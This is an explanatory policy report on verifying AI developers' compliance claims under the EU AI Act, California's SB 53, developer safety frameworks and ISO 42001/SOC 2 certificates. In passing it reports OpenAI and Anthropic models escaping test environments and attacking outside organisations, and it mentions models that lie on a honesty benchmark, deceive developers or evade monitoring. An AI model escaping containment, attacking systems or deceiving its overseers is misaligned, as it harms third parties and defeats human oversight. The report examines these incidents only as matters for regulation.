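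Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply.

A provider can be fined for a misleading answer to a Commission request even if its model breaks no other rule. Accounts differ on what happens if the provider doesn't answer. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is itself an offence, while Euractiv described a slower process in which the Commission sends a further request before the company risks a fine.

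These fines apply to what a developer tells the Commission. Article 101 does not penalise a developer for exaggerating its compliance in a blog post, though EU consumer law might. If the developer repeats the same claim in reply to a formal request, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. Developers therefore have much more reason to be careful in their confidential replies than in the announcements that buyers read.

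Others can also prompt the AI Office to look into a claim. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its provider for breaking the GPAI rules. Their complaints could matter a good deal because these companies are entitled to documentation that the public cannot see, and they may notice when it is missing or wrong. Whistleblowers who work with providers also have a secure channel.

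It is less certain whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers well. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the Office's staff worked on AI safety. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Some outside testing has begun. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Such tests could expose a false claim about a model's abilities, but they do not determine whether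 the provider complies with the Act.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives this date, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives it for the Office's first step. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with that date. Some later accounts begin on 1 September, about a week after companies received the requests. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing that day.

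Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not publish their names. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some, and Cornelißen reports that most requests went to companies outside those informal talks. A letter in August may therefore have meant only that a company was not in close contact with the Commission, and was not a sign that the Commission considered its models especially dangerous.

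The Commission sent the requests about copyright and transparency to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. On safety and security, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Developers make claims about all of these things in their system cards, so the Commission will be able to compare those claims with answers that carry a fine if they are false.

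On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms that she did not name. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office acted after deciding that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Both companies publish unusually long safety documents, so the AI Office's decision is a reason not to treat length as proof of compliance.

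By late November the Commission had asked the companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they took place during testing. The Act does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and its definition of a GPAI model excludes models still in research and development before they reach the market. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those models' risks, and failing to contain a model during testing could be evidence that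 a provider did this badly. If the Act does not cover such incidents, a developer could truthfully claim to comply with it while its unreleased models were breaking into other people's computers.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found either company in breach, and it can close a case without imposing a fine. It can also reopen a case if it later learns that it relied on misleading information.

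## What checks support a claim to follow SB 53 or a safety framework?

SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and lets California's attorney general sue those that break them. No state official approves a model before its release, and the law doesn't require any official to check afterwards that the developer followed its framework. More of the evidence is public in California than in the EU, so anyone can compare a release with the developer's framework.

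The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has made this comparison repeatedly and accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own rules. Each company gave a reason for thinking it had not. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly decided who was right.

### What SB 53 requires

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to frontier models. These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that has never trained a model this large can truthfully say it complies with SB 53 without having done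 anything.

The law also has a narrow subject, catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer could comply fully and still sell a model that gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants.

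Each large frontier developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

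Developers set their own thresholds and decide which safeguards are good enough, because lawmakers specified neither. They must then follow what they decided. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because they could break any specific promise they make.

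A developer can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A reader who checks a release against the framework on the company's website could therefore be using a version that the company replaced up to a month earlier.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and what else they did to fulfil the framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, so in California, unlike in the EU, the card can be the legally required document, and leaving something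 out of it can be a violation.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could have a defence for saying it complied but not for failing to comply.

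Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out a civil penalty that applies only to large frontier developers. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a banned statement, fail to report a serious incident, or fail to follow their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no penalty for them if they do.

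### How anyone would find a breach

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI argues that enforcement will in practice depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The statute largely supports this. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The Office must keep these summaries secure, but the law doesn't require it to check their accuracy. It must review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 15 days of discovering one, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets,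 security or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

Whistleblowers are probably the most important of ARI's three sources, because readers of a system card cannot tell when the developer skipped a test and did not mention it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who files a report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

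A $1 million penalty would be small for the largest companies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, Midas Project, spring 2026) compares it with Anthropic's annualised revenue, then reportedly close to $20 billion. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's cap of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million for a company of that size. However, SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a developer that made the same omission in several releases could face several penalties. A public finding that the developer had broken its own safety rules might also cost it more in lost business than the penalty.

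Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to Gallagher, New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

### Two frameworks, one of them binding

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents that a reader could call their safety framework. One is a policy the company developed for its own purposes, and it wrote the other to satisfy regulators.

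Under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are and sets safeguards to match. In May 2026 it added a second document. OpenAI (2026) said this document applied the relevant parts of the framework to specific regulatory obligations, and called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI states in the new document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that this is its framework under SB 53. That sentence matters more than the announcement because it identifies the rules that the attorney general can enforce. OpenAI adds that this document and the older Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for more on how it governs releases. The attorney general could use this to argue that parts of the Preparedness Framework are binding too, but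 that would be a harder case to make.

OpenAI makes some firm commitments in its Frontier Governance Framework. It will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it first adds enough safeguards. It will also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions could change that judgment. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and much of the rest of the framework is optional. For example, OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, so releasing a model without that input would not obviously break the framework.

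Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, a critic who writes for an organisation that campaigns on this subject, describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

| Document | Must the company follow it under SB 53? | What the company promises |
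|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | To assess and reduce four kinds of risk, and to hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Probably not, except for any parts that the binding document brings in | To rate dangerous capabilities and apply the safeguards that each rating requires |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | To sort risks into tiers, with no fixed safeguards for each tier on Gallagher's reading |
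| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | More detailed commitments, but no longer a commitment to pause |

OpenAI has decent reasons to keep two documents. It says it wants the Preparedness Framework to reflect its evolving practices, to use its own definitions of catastrophic risk where they differ from the law's, and to cover models regardless of how much computation went into them. A company that had to defend every sentence of such a policy in court would probably make it more cautious and less informative.

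Under this arrangement, the state usually cannot directly enforce the most specific promises. SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this, since it covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would not violate the law by breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the attorney general could probably sue if the company knowingly and falsely told the public that it had followed the policy.

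### Grok Code Fast 1

Some accusations against particular releases are much stronger than others. Gallagher describes the xAI and Google cases from the accuser's side, so the companies might dispute the details as well as the conclusions.

In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie. According to Gallagher, the framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

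xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. As Gallagher reports the rule, it has no exception for coding models. Nor is it obvious why it should have one. Coding models often work as agents, taking many steps without a person watching each one, and an agent that misreports what it did can cause more trouble than a chatbot that gives a false answer. One could argue that MASK is a poor test of how a coding model behaves in practice, but xAI chose the benchmark and could have written the exception before the release.

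This looks like a clear breach of the framework, but the release came months before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalties could not apply. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score just under the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate of 49%" but presumably meant that 49% of the answers were dishonest, since the model would pass only in that case.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people cause significant harm through cyberattacks. The Frontier Governance Framework did not exist yet, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the one SB 53 required OpenAI to follow.

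The Midas Project alleged that the "high" rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards aim to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had shown no such autonomy in the company's tests, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But these were proxy tests, because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

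Several outsiders rejected this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, which makes it harder to believe that the new one lacked that ability.

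The safety report gives an inconsistent impression. Gallagher points out that OpenAI writes in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI's defence is weakest on timing. If it knew the rule was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release. Instead, it published the narrower reading in the same report that relied on it. A company isn't really bound by its own rules if it can decide what they mean when they become inconvenient. Still, the timing doesn't prove that the reading was wrong, and none of the critics showed that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods.

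The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has since announced no action over this release. If it did sue, the ambiguity could help OpenAI argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable, and could make a breach harder to prove.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

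A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, which in its view showed that it could safely release the update. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

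The inference is reasonable but unproven. Letting a model reason for longer can raise its score a great deal, so the jump on ARC-AGI-2 does not by itself show that Google had replaced the underlying model. A high score on abstract puzzles also does not mean that a model has become more dangerous. But a rise of more than 50 percentage points is almost certainly a material increase in performance, which is enough to require new evaluations under Google's framework.

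Google may have kept its promise if it ran the further evaluations, but outsiders had no way to see them. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its release, so a week's delay could break the law even if the testing was thorough. Whether this delay did depends on which model Deep Think was running on. Only Google can establish that, and no public ruling has settled the question.

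### The missing risk tiers

The accusation most relevant to how SB 53 works came in September 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Since publishing the Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them.

The framework commits OpenAI to less than Forlini reports. She writes that OpenAI must place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and that each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI describes most of its approach to the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI does not assign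 particular safeguards to each tier or explicitly promise to publish a model's tier.

A missing tier is therefore not automatically a breach. But two other passages in the framework are harder for OpenAI to explain, because they don't include the words "where appropriate". OpenAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

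SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarise such assessments and their results when it releases a model. If OpenAI assessed loss of control as the framework describes, the summary should be in the system card or another public report. If it did not, it failed to do what it told the public it does.

OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating, which Forlini explains as being able to carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. That is close to the Frontier Governance Framework's description of Tier 3 for cyber offence, so a careful reader could work out roughly which tier Astra belongs in. The missing tier therefore leaves out little information about this risk.

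For loss of control, however, readers have nothing to translate into a tier because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. After the Hugging Face attack in July, many readers would have looked up this risk first.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. This doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI had named the newer document as its framework under the law, and the law requires a company to follow its framework. OpenAI therefore cannot treat the document as only an explanation of its practices.

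Judging by the published texts, the Midas Project has a fairly strong case about loss of control and a weak one about harmful manipulation, on which the framework promises very little. OpenAI could still show that it made the required assessments and summarised them somewhere the critics overlooked. As of early December, the attorney general had not said publicly whether he accepted the allegation.

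### What California has done so far

Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. He announced the formal investigation in August 2026 and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 30 September, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

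In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53's penalty clause.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's view that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's definitions help explain why. A model escaping control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

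A developer could therefore lose control of its models, let them break into another company's systems, report nothing to the state and truthfully say it had complied with SB 53's reporting rules. It would still have a separate duty to follow its framework. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning they can normally make few outside connections. An investigator could compare that statement with what happened in July, though one escape would not prove that OpenAI had failed to apply the restriction.

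OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but it later asked California to extend the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another company's security and compromising its confidential information. This would have covered much of what OpenAI's own models had done. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

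OpenAI made its request on 21 August, near the end of the legislative year. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed a bill on independent audits. His deadline for signing bills was 30 September (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). In November, Ziosi said California still needed to get enough information about serious incidents to the government, which suggests that lawmakers had not closed the gap.

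### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by withdrawing it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to put particular safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

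According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on, at great commercial cost. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

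Karnofsky also said he did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls under this pressure. His account of the pressure is good evidence, because an insider has little reason to invent something that makes his own company's findings look less reliable. His view that the company resisted it may well be right, but it deserves less weight because outsiders don't know which result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise, the same problem Mowshowitz raised about CB-2.

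The change could benefit safety by making Anthropic's system cards more candid, because the company has less to lose by reporting a danger when the finding no longer forces a pause. But those findings also have smaller consequences. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's decision fits their prediction, though Karnofsky's explanation suggests that bad incentives inside the company mattered as well as outside pressure.

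SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy was voluntary. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's binding framework, the company could have removed the pause, provided it published the new text within 30 days and gave its reasons. Anthropic could truthfully have said both before and after February that it followed its policy, although the policy's requirements had changed. A buyer who relies on such a statement needs to know which version of the policy it refers to.

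### Should developers write their own rules?

The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards. According to Gallagher, he thinks AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best safety practices, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. A fixed list of tests written in 2025 might well have left out a test for the kind of breakout that happened in July 2026.

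The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, which Ball advised on before joining OpenAI, describes a dilemma for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies gain some power to check those disclosures.

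The disputes partly support this argument. The Midas Project could make its case about GPT-6 Astra only because OpenAI had published a framework that it had a legal duty to follow. Without SB 53, the missing assessment of loss of control would have been an inconsistency between two company documents, and OpenAI would not have been obliged to explain it. Public frameworks also let lawmakers see which parts companies define precisely and which they leave vague.

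Gallagher replies that a company can easily follow weak rules. She expects an audit would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Stricter enforcement would not solve this and could even encourage companies to promise less, because under SB 53 a company with a demanding framework runs more legal risk than one with an undemanding framework. The published frameworks are consistent with this worry, but they don't prove that fear of penalties made them vague. OpenAI's caution about harmful manipulation, for instance, may instead reflect how little anyone knows about measuring such manipulation.

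Gallagher accepts that Ball is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards, and objects only to letting each company write its own. She compares the problem to accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules for American companies under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

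The EU's Code of Practice already goes some way in this direction, because outside experts drafted it. OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU, so the Code's requirement for measurable risk levels could make OpenAI's promises in California more specific. But in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress took that advice, a developer's claim to follow its framework could go back to being a voluntary promise in California, with no SB 53 penalties for breaking it.

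## What do ISO 42001, SOC 2 and similar certificates prove about a model?

A developer can hire an outside firm to examine its work and put the result in writing, even where no law makes it prove its claims. IBM, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all cite such documents. Most show that a company manages its AI work or data security through written procedures that someone has checked. They rarely involve testing a model. AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, does include tests, but these cover finished products rather than the models inside them.

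### What ISO 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that build, sell or use AI. ISO (2023) describes it as a practical way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The organisation must set an AI policy and objectives, assess its risks, and put controls in place to reduce them. A control might be a procedure for recording where training data came from. The organisation must also run internal audits, have senior managers carry out regular reviews, and correct what went wrong. It lists the controls it has adopted, and its reasons for leaving others out, in a statement of applicability.

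ISO 42001 leaves many decisions to the organisation. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", and Manimbo (2026) writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that it does not regulate what AI systems produce. Manimbo runs the ISO and AI services at Schellman, the firm that audited IBM, so he has no commercial reason to understate what the standard covers. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had released a model that the other would have considered too dangerous.

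An ISO 42001 certificate also does not show that a developer obeys the law. Auditors consider whether the management system can help the organisation meet its legal duties, but under the certification rules that NABCB reproduces, their work "is not a legal compliance audit". SIST's *Information technology* (2026), published in May by Slovenia's standards body, is the text of ISO 42001 adopted as a European standard, with "EN" added to its name. The new label may mislead European buyers, because adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

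### How the audit works

The certifier does the first audit in two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the organisation's documents to learn how it designed the management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice and whether the organisation follows its own policies and procedures. Under ISO 42001, as under SB 53, the developer therefore writes many of the rules it has to follow.

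Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. They see only a sample of the evidence, and must tell the client that this makes their conclusions less certain. The rules don't list running the model as an audit method. A developer can withhold its source code and raw data from the auditors as confidential, but the certifier must refuse to go ahead if it can't audit adequately without them.

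Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in IT or data protection and at least one year of experience related to AI. This seems reasonable for judging whether a company keeps proper records of its safety tests, but it would not qualify anyone to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

If the auditors find a major failure to meet the standard, the certifier must confirm that the client has fixed it before granting the certificate. For a minor failure, the client only needs an acceptable plan to fix it, so a newly certified company may still have minor failures that its auditors know about.

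An ISO 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which may cover only part of the management system, and audits the whole system again before the certificate expires. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

AI developers release models much more often than certifiers make their annual visits. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and all three could fall between two visits. Clients must promptly tell the certifier about major changes to the management system, but a new model developed under existing procedures may not count as a major change.

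### Who checks the certifiers

Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, oversee certifiers. For example, NABCB, another accreditation body, uses a checklist of requirements on matters such as auditors' skills and conflicts of interest. The certifier writes down which of its own documents meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark each answer yes or no. Staff from an accreditation body may also watch an audit.

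Accreditation takes some effort. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reported that Schellman spent eight months becoming the first firm that ANAB accredited for ISO 42001. But an accreditation body doesn't vouch for the certifier's clients. In its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, which predates ISO 42001, UKAS stated that the firm had "the systems and processes in place" to provide competent certification. The accreditation body mainly examines the certifier's procedures, and the certifier mainly examines the developer's.

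Accreditation makes certificates easier to verify. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page, any country with a member of the International Accreditation Forum recognises certificates from Schellman. Google Cloud directs customers to IAF CertSearch, a public database where they can look up its certificate instead of relying on a logo.

### Reading a certificate

A certificate's scope statement lists the activities the auditors examined, but developers don't always publish it. Anthropic lists ISO 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, and has a separate page for consumer products such as the free version of Claude. Customers can request the documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public entry in an industry register, gives a date in October 2025 but no scope. IBM's article on its audit also omits the scope statement.

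Automation Anywhere, which sells AI agents and other automation software, has published its full certificate online. The audit firm A-LIGN issued this *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which a buyer could read as follows.

| Part of the certificate | What A-LIGN wrote | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The management system "supporting" the company's AI products, including agents, its own models and outside suppliers' models | The auditors looked at how the company manages these products |
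| Hosting | Cloud accounts at Amazon and Google that the company manages | Software on a customer's own servers may fall outside the scope |
| Roles | "AI Provider and AI User" | The company's role as a developer of models is less clear |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | The buyer needs this separate document to see which controls the company adopted |
| Dates | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | The buyer should ask A-LIGN whether the certificate is still valid, since it could have suspended it |
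| Notice | The certificate "shall in no way imply" that products or services are certified | Automation Anywhere may not advertise a "certified" agent |

The outside models in the scope come through services such as Azure OpenAI and AWS Bedrock. A-LIGN could examine how Automation Anywhere chooses and uses these models, but not how their developers trained them. As a supplier, AWS likewise warns customers that using its services does not make them certified "by association."

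The roles A-LIGN lists are odd because they leave out "AI producer", ISO's term for an organisation that develops AI systems, even though the scope includes the company's "homegrown models". This may only be loose labelling, since the scope also mentions design and development. A buyer who cares about those models may want to ask about the missing role.

Some companies state the certificate's limits in their publicity. ServiceNow, which sells business software, says in a footnote to its announcement that the certification covers only its AI management system. Google Cloud is less careful, and lists the Gemini app itself among the things "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". IBM likewise described Granite itself as certified.

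Certifiers can be more direct than their clients about what a certificate doesn't prove. EY CertifyPoint warns on a *Certificate* for Google's quality management, issued under a different ISO standard, that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. EY CertifyPoint cites the limits of sampling as the reason, and adds that the certificate doesn't exempt Google from any legal duty.

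Buyers also need to check the number of the standard. IBM holds a certificate under ISO 27001 as well, which covers information security. Bureau Veritas' *Certificate* (2026) covers IBM's software, consulting and research worldwide. A salesperson who describes IBM as "ISO certified" could be referring to this certificate, which is not about AI.

### SOC 2

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on how a company protects its service and its customers' data. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company chooses which of the others to include. The company designs its own controls to meet the criteria, such as a rule that staff lose access to customer data on the day they leave.

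In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Type 2 is much better evidence, because a company could write a good rule about departing staff the day before a Type 1 examination and never apply it.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report for customers is a Type 2 report covering July 2025 to June 2026. It includes every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category is the closest to a check on whether a service gives the right output, but even an accountant assessing it wouldn't normally measure how often a chatbot is wrong.

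Only customers with an account on OpenAI's trust portal can read the report. This is normal, because a full SOC 2 report describes a company's defences in detail that could help an attacker, and the AICPA restricts it to readers who know enough about the service to interpret it. But the full report contains the most useful information, including the accountant's tests, any controls that failed and whether the accountant's opinion was favourable. A company can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report even if its accountant found serious problems. Some companies also publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, which leaves out the detailed test results.

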